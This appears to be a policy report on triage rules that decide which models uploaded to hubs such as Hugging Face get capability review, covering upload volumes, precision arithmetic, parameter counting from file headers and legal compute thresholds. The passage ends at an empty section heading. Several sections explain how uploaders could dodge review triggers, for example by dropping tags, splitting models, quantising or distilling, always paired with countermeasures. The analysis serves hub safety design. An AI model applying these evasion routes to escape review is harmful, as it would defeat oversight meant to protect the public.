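# Triage rules for deciding which uploaded AI models need capability review

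## What model hubs receive and how a triage rule is judged

A model hub is a website where anyone can upload an AI model for other people to download. Hugging Face runs the largest one. Most uploads are harmless, such as speech recognisers, translation models, hobby chatbots and image generators tuned to one cartoon style. A few may give a downloader real help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens, but a list of files does not show which ones. Identifying them requires a capability review, in which people or automated evaluations test a model for abilities that could cause serious harm.

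Model hubs receive thousands of new models every day, and Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, call manual review of them impractical. A hub that wants to run capability reviews therefore needs a triage rule for deciding which uploads to review. The rule consists of triggers, which are properties that send an upload to review, such as its size, its scientific subject, or its descent from a model that the hub has already put on a list.

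Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a hub can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Removal does much less to stop motivated misusers, who can look for a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. A review is therefore most useful before the first download, and becomes less useful each day the model stays up.

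### What an upload contains

Most of an upload consists of weight files. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. A short configuration file gives the model's architecture and dimensions, such as the number of layers. Language models also come with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model takes as input. Some uploads include their own Python code because the standard software cannot run an unusual design. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 such repositories across five hubs.

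The uploader also attaches a model card, which contains structured metadata and free text about the model's purpose, training data and limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) lists the structured data that Hugging Face holds for each model: its name, author, task (such as text generation or image classification), software library, creation date, downloads, likes, and tags for details such as licence, language and parent model. Downloads and likes don't help a triage rule on the first day, because every model starts with none.

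A model will not run unless its weights, configuration and tokenizer are correct, but its model card can be wrong or missing. So of the properties a hub might use to trigger a review, it can read some from files that have to work, but for others it has only the uploader's claims.

Many uploads are derivatives, meaning they were made from another model's weights. A fine-tune is a model trained further on new data. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that works only with its base model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. A quantised copy stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Derivatives accumulate quickly. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 of them, over five generations, back to one IBM language model. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's own release, thirteen were quantised copies.

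### How many arrive, and how much the uploaders write down

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) provide the best recent count in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from the hub. Uploaders created 1,145,805 of those in 2025, or about 3,140 a day, compared with 100,576 in all of 2022. The 2022 figure is probably too high. Laufer and colleagues found that Hugging Face had assigned the date 2 March 2022 to every older model, so the 2022 total seems to include models from earlier years.

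A triage rule would have to handle at least 3,140 uploads a day. Erfan and colleagues counted only repositories that were still public when they took their snapshot, so the figure omits any that had been deleted by then. It also counts each repository once, no matter how often its owner replaces the weights. A rule that checks only new repositories would miss those replacements.

Erfan and colleagues wanted to know how much information a program can extract about a model from its repository. They took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total, and used an open-source generator from the software-security group OWASP to produce an AI bill of materials for each. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its makers say about it, with fields such as datasets, licence and limitations. The generator reads the public files and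 fills in whatever fields it can. The team then counted the filled fields.

Of the 97,940 records, 38,542 (39.35%) listed datasets, about 25% listed hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), and 9.76% included some assessment of safety risk. Only four had an entry for the model's domain. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. A hub that used these fields for triage would find most entries empty or filled with placeholder text.

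The lowest figures may be too low. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every record. It is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 uploaders wrote what their model was for, and Erfan and colleagues warn that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The same problem may well explain why domain had only four entries. A hub that wrote its own software to read the free text of model cards would surely find more than four models with a stated subject. The figure for datasets looks more reliable, since uploaders can declare datasets in the structured metadata and the generator evidently picks them up.

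The selection of models has the opposite effect. Every model in the sample had over 100 downloads, while a triage rule has to be applied to models that nobody has downloaded yet, most of which never become popular. Their documentation is probably thinner. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models, popular or not, and found that 67% had any model card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. They also found that derivative models tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more template text.

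Documentation also tends to be concentrated in the same models. In the sample of Erfan and colleagues, 65% of the models that linked to a research paper also declared a dataset, compared with 35% of those without a paper. Of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper, 1.33% had any safety-risk information. A rule that relies on declarations will therefore have the most information about academic releases. Missing information about a model's parents is a similar gap.

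### What hubs check today

Hubs check uploads, mostly for files that could harm the computer that opens them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several hubs and finds that only Hugging Face has active and documented security measures. It scans for malware, for secrets, such as passwords, that uploaders accidentally leave in their files, and for unsafe pickle files. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run whatever code its author hid inside. According to its *Third-party scanner* documentation, Hugging Face also sends files to outside scanners, including Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for exploits in pickle and other formats. An upload that passes gets a "Safe" label.

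The other hubs in the comparison do less. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on restricted file formats. Kaggle relies on its community and on the isolated environment where users run code, and PyTorch Hub offers no hub-level protection.

A "safe" result means that the file is safe to open, whatever the model in it can do. Someone could fine-tune a language model to write convincing phishing emails and save it in a clean file, and these scanners would find nothing wrong with it. But the scanning shows that a hub can automatically check uploads at this volume and attach the result to the page where people download the model. A triage rule needs the hub to do both.

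Harmful models go through a slower process, usually after somebody complains. Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe the case of GPT-4chan in *Moderating model marketplaces*. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took an open language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. He disliked the experiment but was willing to keep the model online with more disclaimers and without the one-click demo. Staff later blocked access altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

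Gorwa and Veale think hubs can moderate models partly as social networks moderate posts, because models contain content and can reproduce what they saw in training. But models are also tools that other people can use in ways their makers never planned. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but someone has to run a model on the right tasks to learn what it can do. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs were regulating themselves through licences, access restrictions and some automated moderation, without clear legal or policy guidance.

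GPT-4chan was also easy to notice because its maker had announced it in a video that drew tens of thousands of views, whereas a triage rule is meant for uploads that nobody announces.

### Who has asked for more

The most prominent recent demands concern sexual deepfakes. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing Spaces, which are demos that run on Hugging Face's servers. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine undressed an AI-generated woman on request, and that only 3% of the Spaces the group audited moderated their output. The group asked for prompts to be filtered and images screened across the whole platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*. Hugging Face replied that it took the report seriously but that the researchers'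 methods produce many false positives, according to Ubiratã Online's *Hugging Face sob fogo cruzado*, which draws on the news agency AFP. The proposed filters would not affect models that people download and run on their own computers, because they act only on models running on Hugging Face's servers.

Journalists have made a similar point about hacking. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safety training removed. Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up.

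Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has come closest to proposing triage. After it held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang suggested in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that hosting services could review models "meeting specific criteria" before they go up. They do not say which criteria. The reviewers would check paperwork, including whether the documentation is complete, whether the guidance for users is adequate, and whether there is evidence that somebody tested the model. They leave the testing itself to developers. They add that the field still needs to identify which categories of models warrant extra evaluation, which is the purpose of a triage rule.

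They also give the case against such reviews. Developers often publish early and revise in public, which is harder if each upload needs review first. Some projects are open from the start, so there is no finished model to review. And a hub that approves models before hosting them begins to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform, which could change what it is responsible for. The first objection is much weaker if the rule stops only a handful of uploads, and whether it can do that depends on the arithmetic below.

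Two other bodies have addressed related questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers techniques for tracing where a model came from, and identifies building them into the platforms that distribute models as the likely main barrier to adoption. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) mentions a threshold of 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting training compute) for biological AI models. The centre was advising a US government institute, though, not hubs.

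No hub policy or outside proposal to hubs appears to specify which properties of an upload should trigger capability review. Any such rule would be new, and somebody would have to show that it works.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Judging a rule takes three numbers. The miss rate is the share of models needing review that the rule lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of models not needing review that the rule flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that did need review. The public can use the miss rate to judge how much danger gets past the rule, and the hub can use precision to judge how much of its reviewers' time is wasted. Precision depends heavily on how rare dangerous uploads are, which the rule's designers do not control.

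Suppose that 1 upload in 10,000 needs review, a made-up figure because nobody has measured the real one. At 3,140 uploads a day, the hub receives about 0.3 such models daily, or roughly two a week. Suppose also that the rule has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be a respectable result in most published tests of a classifier. The rule then catches 90% of the 0.3 models that need review and also flags 1% of the other 3,140 or so, which is about 31 models. Reviewers get about 32 models a day, of which about 0.3 need review, so precision is about 0.9%.

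Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the number of flagged models to about 3.4 a day and raises precision to about 8%.

| False-alarm rate | Models flagged per day | Of these, in need of review | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 47% |

The general formula, with p for the share of uploads that need review, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

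precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When p is tiny, m hardly matters to precision. Eliminating misses entirely would raise precision in the first row only from 0.9% to 1%. Precision depends mainly on the size of f relative to p, and it is near one half when the two are about equal. A designer who wants to spare reviewers unnecessary work should therefore reduce false alarms first. If the concern is models that get through without review, the designer should look at the miss rate, because precision barely reflects it.

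The precision estimate also depends on the guess for p, the share of uploads that need review. If 1 upload in 1,000 needs review, the rule with the 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 8%. If 1 in 100,000 does, precision drops below 0.1%, and reviewers might work for a month without finding a model that needs review.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on how much work a review takes. A hub could easily handle 32 reviews a day if each were an automated test that took an hour on one machine. If each took a biologist a week, the hub would need a far more precise rule or a quicker check before the full review. In the case shown in the first row of the table, about 11,500 harmless models a year would also wait in a queue, and their owners would have reason to complain, as Hugging Face did about AI Forensics' false positives.

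False alarms can also come in clusters, which the averages don't show. Derivatives share most of their properties with their parent, so a trigger that fires on one popular model may fire on its hundred quantised copies in the same week, and either all of those alerts are false alarms or none are. A hub would do well to plan for weeks with many false alarms and to let one review cover a whole family when its members are true copies.

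### What a clean test record proves

To get into the lower rows of the table, a hub has to know that its false-alarm rate is very small, which is hard to establish. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 100 harmless models, its false-alarm rate could still be above zero.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of a detector that made no errors in testing. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 trials without an error the bound is 3%, so a detector with a perfect score could still raise about 94 false alarms a day at a hub with 3,140 daily uploads, which would make it unusable.

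A researcher can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many harmless models to test. Supporting a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless models with no false alarms, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. That is feasible, since hubs hold millions of harmless models. The trials must be independent, though, and 3,000 fine-tunes of the same base model may behave much like one trial. The bound also means little if the test set is very different from what people upload.

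Miss rates are harder to measure because the models needed for the test are rare. Checking a random sample of the uploads that the rule let through barely works. In the illustration, about one in 100,000 of those uploads is a miss. A hub could review 1,000 of them at great expense, find no misses, and conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged uploads need review, a bound thirty times the share it assumed for all uploads at the start. The hub therefore has to estimate the miss rate from known cases, meaning models it already knows to be dangerous or stand-ins that its staff have made for the purpose. With 30 such cases and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is still about 10%.

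### When uploaders know the rule

A measured miss rate describes uploads made before the rule existed. Once the rule is public, people who want to evade it will look at which properties it checks and change the ones that are easiest to change. If a share a of them succeeds, the miss rate rises from m to m + a(1 − m). In the illustration, if half succeed, it rises from 10% to 55%. Harmless uploaders have no reason to adapt, so the number of false alarms stays the same and precision falls by half.

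There is already some evidence that uploaders adapt in an organised way. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how a community of deepfake makers archived over 5,000 models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, against the site's stated policy. Having to rewrite a description would not have stopped people who were willing to save and re-upload so many models.

However, Stokel-Walker found thousands of models openly carrying tags such as "uncensored", and a rule that selected models by those tags would catch all of them today. Uploaders can be open because the tag currently has no downside for them. If it began to trigger review, some would keep it, out of habit or because their audience finds them through it, and others would drop it, but nobody has measured how many would do each.

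Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a hub should show its review criteria to model providers and the public. This is fairer to uploaders, and the rule would probably not stay secret anyway, because uploaders can see which of their uploads get held up and share what they learn. It seems wiser to assume that uploaders know the rule and to judge each trigger by how much work it would take them to avoid it. Hiding what the weights show takes more work than giving a false name or leaving the description empty, which takes a minute. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that people can get around tracing techniques with some effort, but still considers them useful, as fingerprints are to the police.

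## Parameter count and declared training compute

Parameter count is the hardest property of an upload to lie about, because the hub holds the weight file and can nearly always measure its size. Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, so a model with eight billion parameters has to come with eight billion numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators often use it as a sign of what a model can do, but the weight file doesn't record it, so a hub mostly has to take the uploader's word for it.

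### Counting parameters from the file header

Many language models come in safetensors, a file format Hugging Face created to replace pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header, which comes next as readable text. The header lists every tensor in the file, with its name, data type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the grid of weights that connects one layer to the next. The tensor data fill the rest of the file.

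A program can therefore count the parameters without downloading the weights. It fetches the first eight bytes, which give the length of the header, and then fetches the header itself. It multiplies the dimensions of each tensor and adds up the results, so a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 contributes 16,777,216 parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the hub already does this to display model sizes, and the count for BLOOM, a large open language model, is 176,247,271,424. Big models are split into several files, with an index that lists which tensor is in which file. Hugging Face's parser reads the header of each file in the index and adds the counts together, according to its source code. This takes very little computation, even for a few thousand uploads a day.

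The hub can trust the tensor shapes in the header, even though the uploader's software writes them, because they have to agree with the data. For example, one tensor in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 numbers of four bytes each, and its start and end positions are exactly 3,072 bytes apart. The format also forbids gaps, so every byte of data has to belong to some tensor. If an uploader wrote smaller shapes into the header, there would be bytes left over and the standard library would reject the file. The header also has room for free text, where an uploader could put any parameter total, and the hub should ignore that text when counting.

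The count can be slightly too high. For GPT-2 it is 137,022,720, although the model has about 124 million parameters. The file also stores a fixed grid of 1,024 by 1,024 values for each of the 12 layers, and the count includes these values even though training never changes them. An error of this size hardly matters for a trigger set in billions of parameters.

People often share quantised copies as GGUF files, and the parser in Hugging Face's *@huggingface/gguf* can read their tensor lists remotely. A pickle file has no comparable header, but its size gives a rough parameter count, because file size equals the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, as the University of Virginia's *Finding Model Size on Hugging Face* explains. A 16-gigabyte file could hold 4 billion parameters at four bytes each, 8 billion at two, or 32 billion at half a byte. If the hub can't tell how many bytes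 each parameter takes, it should assume the largest parameter count.

Unusual file names can keep a model's size from being displayed. mahaswec, a doctoral candidate working on open-source governance, asked on Hugging Face's forum why several repositories with safetensors files showed no size. A reply explained that the site displays a size only if the repository has a file called model.safetensors or the matching index. One of the repositories held an adapter under a different name. A triage rule that relied on the displayed size would skip every repository without one. To avoid this, the hub would have to read the header of every weight file, whatever its name.

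### Where the simple count goes wrong

Quantised copies often appear to have fewer parameters than they do. At four bits per weight, two weights fit into one byte, and some software stores the pair as a single element. A user in the forum thread *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization* found a layer listed with 29,360,128 elements, half its actual number of weights. Software that packs four-bit weights into 32-bit elements would show one-eighth of the true count, so a 70-billion-parameter model would appear to have about 9 billion.

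The hub can correct for this using the configuration file, which usually records how many bits each weight takes and has to be right for the model to run. File size provides a check. OpenAI's model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models lists the larger one at 116.83 billion parameters and 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes), or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. This is consistent with OpenAI storing over 90% of the weights at 4.25 bits. A hub that assumed the usual 16 bits would have estimated 33 billion parameters for this model and 7 billion for the smaller one, which has 21 billion.

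For the gpt-oss models, a trigger could count either total or active parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model has 116.83 billion parameters in total, but only 5.13 billion are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the active count determines how much computing each token takes. Neither is a perfect guide to ability. A trigger that used active parameters would rank the larger gpt-oss model below an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, which is hard to defend, so the total is the safer choice. The hub also gets the total from the header without further work.

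An adapter's header gives only the adapter's own size. A common design represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. If the large grid is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 16 wide, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1%. An adapter can't run without its base model, so the hub should add the base model's parameters to the count if it knows which model that is. If it doesn't, the 4,096 in the adapter's shapes still shows how wide the base must be.

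An uploader could also split a model across several repositories, each under the limit. Downloaders would have to reassemble the model before standard software could load it, which would deter many of them. Splitting the model would also leave signs that a program can detect. The configuration file might describe 80 layers when the repository has tensors for only 20, or the index might list files that aren't there. A hub can compare the tensors the configuration implies with those in the repository and have a person review incomplete models, some of which will be interrupted uploads.

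With these corrections, a size limit is hard to cheat. To get under it, an uploader has to remove parts of the model or train a smaller one to imitate it, which takes effort and usually makes the model less capable. The limit's main weakness is that so many models are below it without any cheating.

### What training compute measures

Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as on size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives what he calls the standard formula:

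C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

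Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Now suppose that somebody downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred books:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The fine-tune adds about three millionths of the original compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip commonly used for AI, can do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need more than 70 years for the original training and about two hours for the fine-tune. Chips run below full speed in real training, but the fine-tune would still finish within a day.

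A trigger on added compute would therefore miss almost every fine-tune. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP would catch this one, but it would also flag any 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens, and a hub has no reason to send every student project of that size to capability review.

Large developers fine-tune more heavily than hobbyists. Heim and Koessler estimate that their fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original training compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A compute trigger might catch the 14% case, but it would miss someone who spends an evening training a chatbot on phishing emails.

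The hub could instead count inherited compute, adding the compute the uploader used to the compute used to train the base model. Every derivative of the 8-billion-parameter model would then have a total of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP or slightly more, including quantised copies and fine-tunes that only change a chatbot's style, so a limit would flag either all of them or none. Whether a fine-tune is dangerous depends mostly on what data went into it, and compute measures only how much data there was.

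### How quickly a size limit ages

Any fixed limit on size or compute is based on the assumption that models below it can't do much harm, which becomes less reliable each year as developers find better ways to train. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even the low end of that range is fast compared with how often most organisations revise their rules.

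These estimates are for compute, so a hub that sets its limit in parameters has to convert them. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², so the parameter count is proportional to the square root of compute. Dividing compute by 3 divides the parameter count by about 1.7, and dividing compute by 60 divides it by about 7.7.

Suppose a hub sets its limit at 10 billion parameters today because no smaller model has the abilities that concern it. The table shows how small a model with the same abilities could be later.

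| | Slow estimate (3× a year) | Fast estimate (60× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| After one year | 5.8 billion | 1.3 billion |
| After two years | 3.3 billion | 170 million |

The conversion is crude and may well understate how fast small models improve, because developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (the 8-billion-parameter model in the example had 1,875). But the estimates are for general ability. A small model has less room to store facts, so if a dangerous task depends on a lot of specialist knowledge, the minimum model size for it may fall more slowly.

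Users can also get more out of a small model by running it longer on each question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when running a model can usually make up for about 100 times less in training. By the same square-root conversion, that reduction in training compute would correspond to a tenfold difference in size. The downloader decides how long to run the model, so the hub can't detect this from the upload.

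A fixed limit also produces more false alarms as it ages, because chips get cheaper, more people can afford to train large models, and sizes that were once rare become ordinary. Heim and Koessler mention this as a reason to raise compute thresholds and better training methods as a reason to lower them, and say the right direction isn't obvious. A hub could avoid relying on forecasts by running its capability review every few months on the best small models available. It could then set the limit somewhat below the size of the smallest model that shows a worrying ability, though between tests it would still have to guess whether the limit was right.

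### The thresholds in law

A hub could adopt a threshold from legislation instead of setting its own. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying guidelines contain the most detailed set of thresholds.

The lowest EU threshold is 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than this and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The threshold comes from non-binding guidelines of July 2025, not from the Act itself. The Commission seems to have been unsure where to set it, since Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, gives the draft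 figure as 10^22.

The Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above the threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and poses systemic risk, so the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can contest this classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt.

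Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter example, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so exceeding it would require fine-tuning on more than 5 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as in the fine-tune above. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives the rule in absolute terms, as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The Commission set the bar high so that most people who adapt models would have no new obligations. A hub that used the one-third rule would exempt the same people from capability review.

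The usual training compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 used this threshold while it was in effect, from October 2023 until January 2025. California's SB 53 now uses it and, according to Rahman, imposes duties that include transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

| Threshold | Source | What it triggers | Status in October 2026 |
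|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | Duties of a general-purpose model provider | Duties apply since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | Same dates |
| One third of the original compute | EU guidelines | Modifier becomes a provider | Same dates |
| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the US government | Ended January 2025 |
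| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting | In force |

For models that were already on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

These numbers work badly as triggers at a hub. Rahman names Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as the published open model with the most training compute, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a trigger at 10^26 would have missed every open model published by then. A trigger at 10^25 would have caught Llama but missed DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model trained with 3.3 × 10^24. A trigger at 10^23 is low enough to catch a one-billion-parameter model trained on about 17 trillion tokens. It would also catch the derivatives of most popular language models if the hub counted inherited compute, but hardly any derivatives if the hub counted only added compute.

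Compute thresholds suit the laws' purpose, which is to determine which companies owe duties to a regulator, because those companies know how much compute they used. PPC Land, a trade publication, quotes the Commission's guidelines as calling compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", but that isn't true for a website that receives the finished file. A company also crosses a legal threshold once per model, whereas a hub has to decide again for every model derived from that model.

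California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did cover models derived from regulated ones. It would have treated a fine-tune of a very large model as a new regulated model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the bill had a separate category for smaller fine-tunes, unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software. That category depended on what a model was made from, so a copy of a regulated model would have stayed in scope regardless of compute. For a model hub, this category is a better precedent than any of the numerical thresholds.

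### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds. They call compute a crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Regulators would then use evaluations to decide what the developer has to do. A triage rule for uploaded models is very similar to that initial filter.

Supporters of training compute thresholds cite several advantages. Compute correlates with ability because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute spent on training and how well a model predicts its data. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A threshold is hard to evade because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify how much compute was used. And because compute tracks cost,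 a threshold spares small developers and applies to well-funded ones.

Most of these advantages don't apply to a hub. An estimate made before training doesn't help a hub that first learns of a model when someone uploads it. Cloud companies may know how many chips a customer rented, but they don't share that with Hugging Face. Exempting small developers is reasonable when the aim is to distribute paperwork, but a hub is looking for dangerous uploads, and some of those come from people with one graphics card. Training compute still correlates with ability across models trained from scratch, but that correlation doesn't help the hub distinguish between two fine-tunes of the same base.

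Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the compute calculation, partly because it uses so little compute and partly because people fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would require a new measurement each time. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If so, a small amount of extra work can matter a great deal. A regulator can address this by requiring the original developer to test for the effects of such improvements. The hub receives the fine-tuned models themselves, so if it left out fine-tuning, it would ignore most of what it hosts.

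The main critic is Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. Their reply seems fair for the regulation of a few big companies, because a threshold that only prompts a regulator to talk to a company can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage. It is less convincing for a hub, where an upload that doesn't set off a trigger gets no further attention. Barnett's figures also support Hooker on obsolescence. On the slow estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take only about 10^24 after two years.

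Pistillo and Villalobos accept compute thresholds and look for ways developers could get under them. One is model reuse, in which a developer uses an existing model to train a new one. The most familiar form is distillation, in which the new model learns from the old one's outputs. They recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times, so a model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one that took 10^25. Another is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They give savings of 20% to 76% for this method. They warn that these figures are rough because the experiments behind them weren't designed to measure savings.

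Regulators could ask developers which models they started from and adjust the compute total accordingly, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. A hub could ask too, but an uploader who wanted to hide the older model would not mention it, and a distilled model's file contains no record of its teacher. This matters even when no developer is trying to avoid scrutiny, because distillation is a normal way to make a small model good. A hub will receive many capable distilled models with low compute from people who don't know about compute thresholds.

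The argument for using compute as a first filter holds for new models from large developers, but these are a tiny share of uploads and the ones a hub is least likely to overlook.

### What a hub can infer from size alone

Even where training compute would be informative, the hub has no good way to check it. The formula needs the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, but the file shows only N. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up the same space whether its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens or a few million. The uploader may declare a figure in the model card, but few do, and a wrong figure doesn't affect how the model runs.

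Parameter count still gives a rough range for training compute. The table applies C ≈ 6ND to four model sizes and three amounts of training data. The first column uses the rule of thumb above, 20 tokens per parameter, and the last uses an assumed ceiling of 50 trillion tokens, more than three times what the example model received.

| Parameters | 20 tokens per parameter | 15 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens |
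|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 8 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 405 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The range covers a factor of 2,500 for the smallest model, which makes it useless as an estimate, and a factor of six for the largest. The right-hand column is more helpful because it gives an upper bound. With a ceiling of 50 trillion tokens, a model needs at least 33 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the hub can conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model is below that threshold without asking anyone. A 70-billion-parameter model may be on either side of it.

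For mixture-of-experts models, using the total parameter count instead of the active count makes the bound much looser. If OpenAI had trained the larger gpt-oss model on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the total count would give 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's higher threshold, while the active count would give 4.6 × 10^23, less than a twentieth as much. The hub can usually work out the active count from the configuration file, which lists the number of experts and how many the model uses for each token.

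The bound covers only the compute used to train this set of parameters. It excludes training a teacher model or a larger model pruned to make this one. It also excludes generating synthetic training data, which the AI Act does count. A small model can therefore stay well within the bound even when a great deal of compute went into producing it, and such models often perform best for their size.

Since the bound on training compute comes entirely from parameter count, a trigger based on it would be equivalent to a size limit. A declared figure adds information only when it is high. If an uploader states that a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, the hub has little reason to doubt it and can send the model to review. A low or blank figure shouldn't exempt a model from any triage rule. If a blank did, uploaders could avoid review by leaving the field empty.

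## Scientific and biological domain

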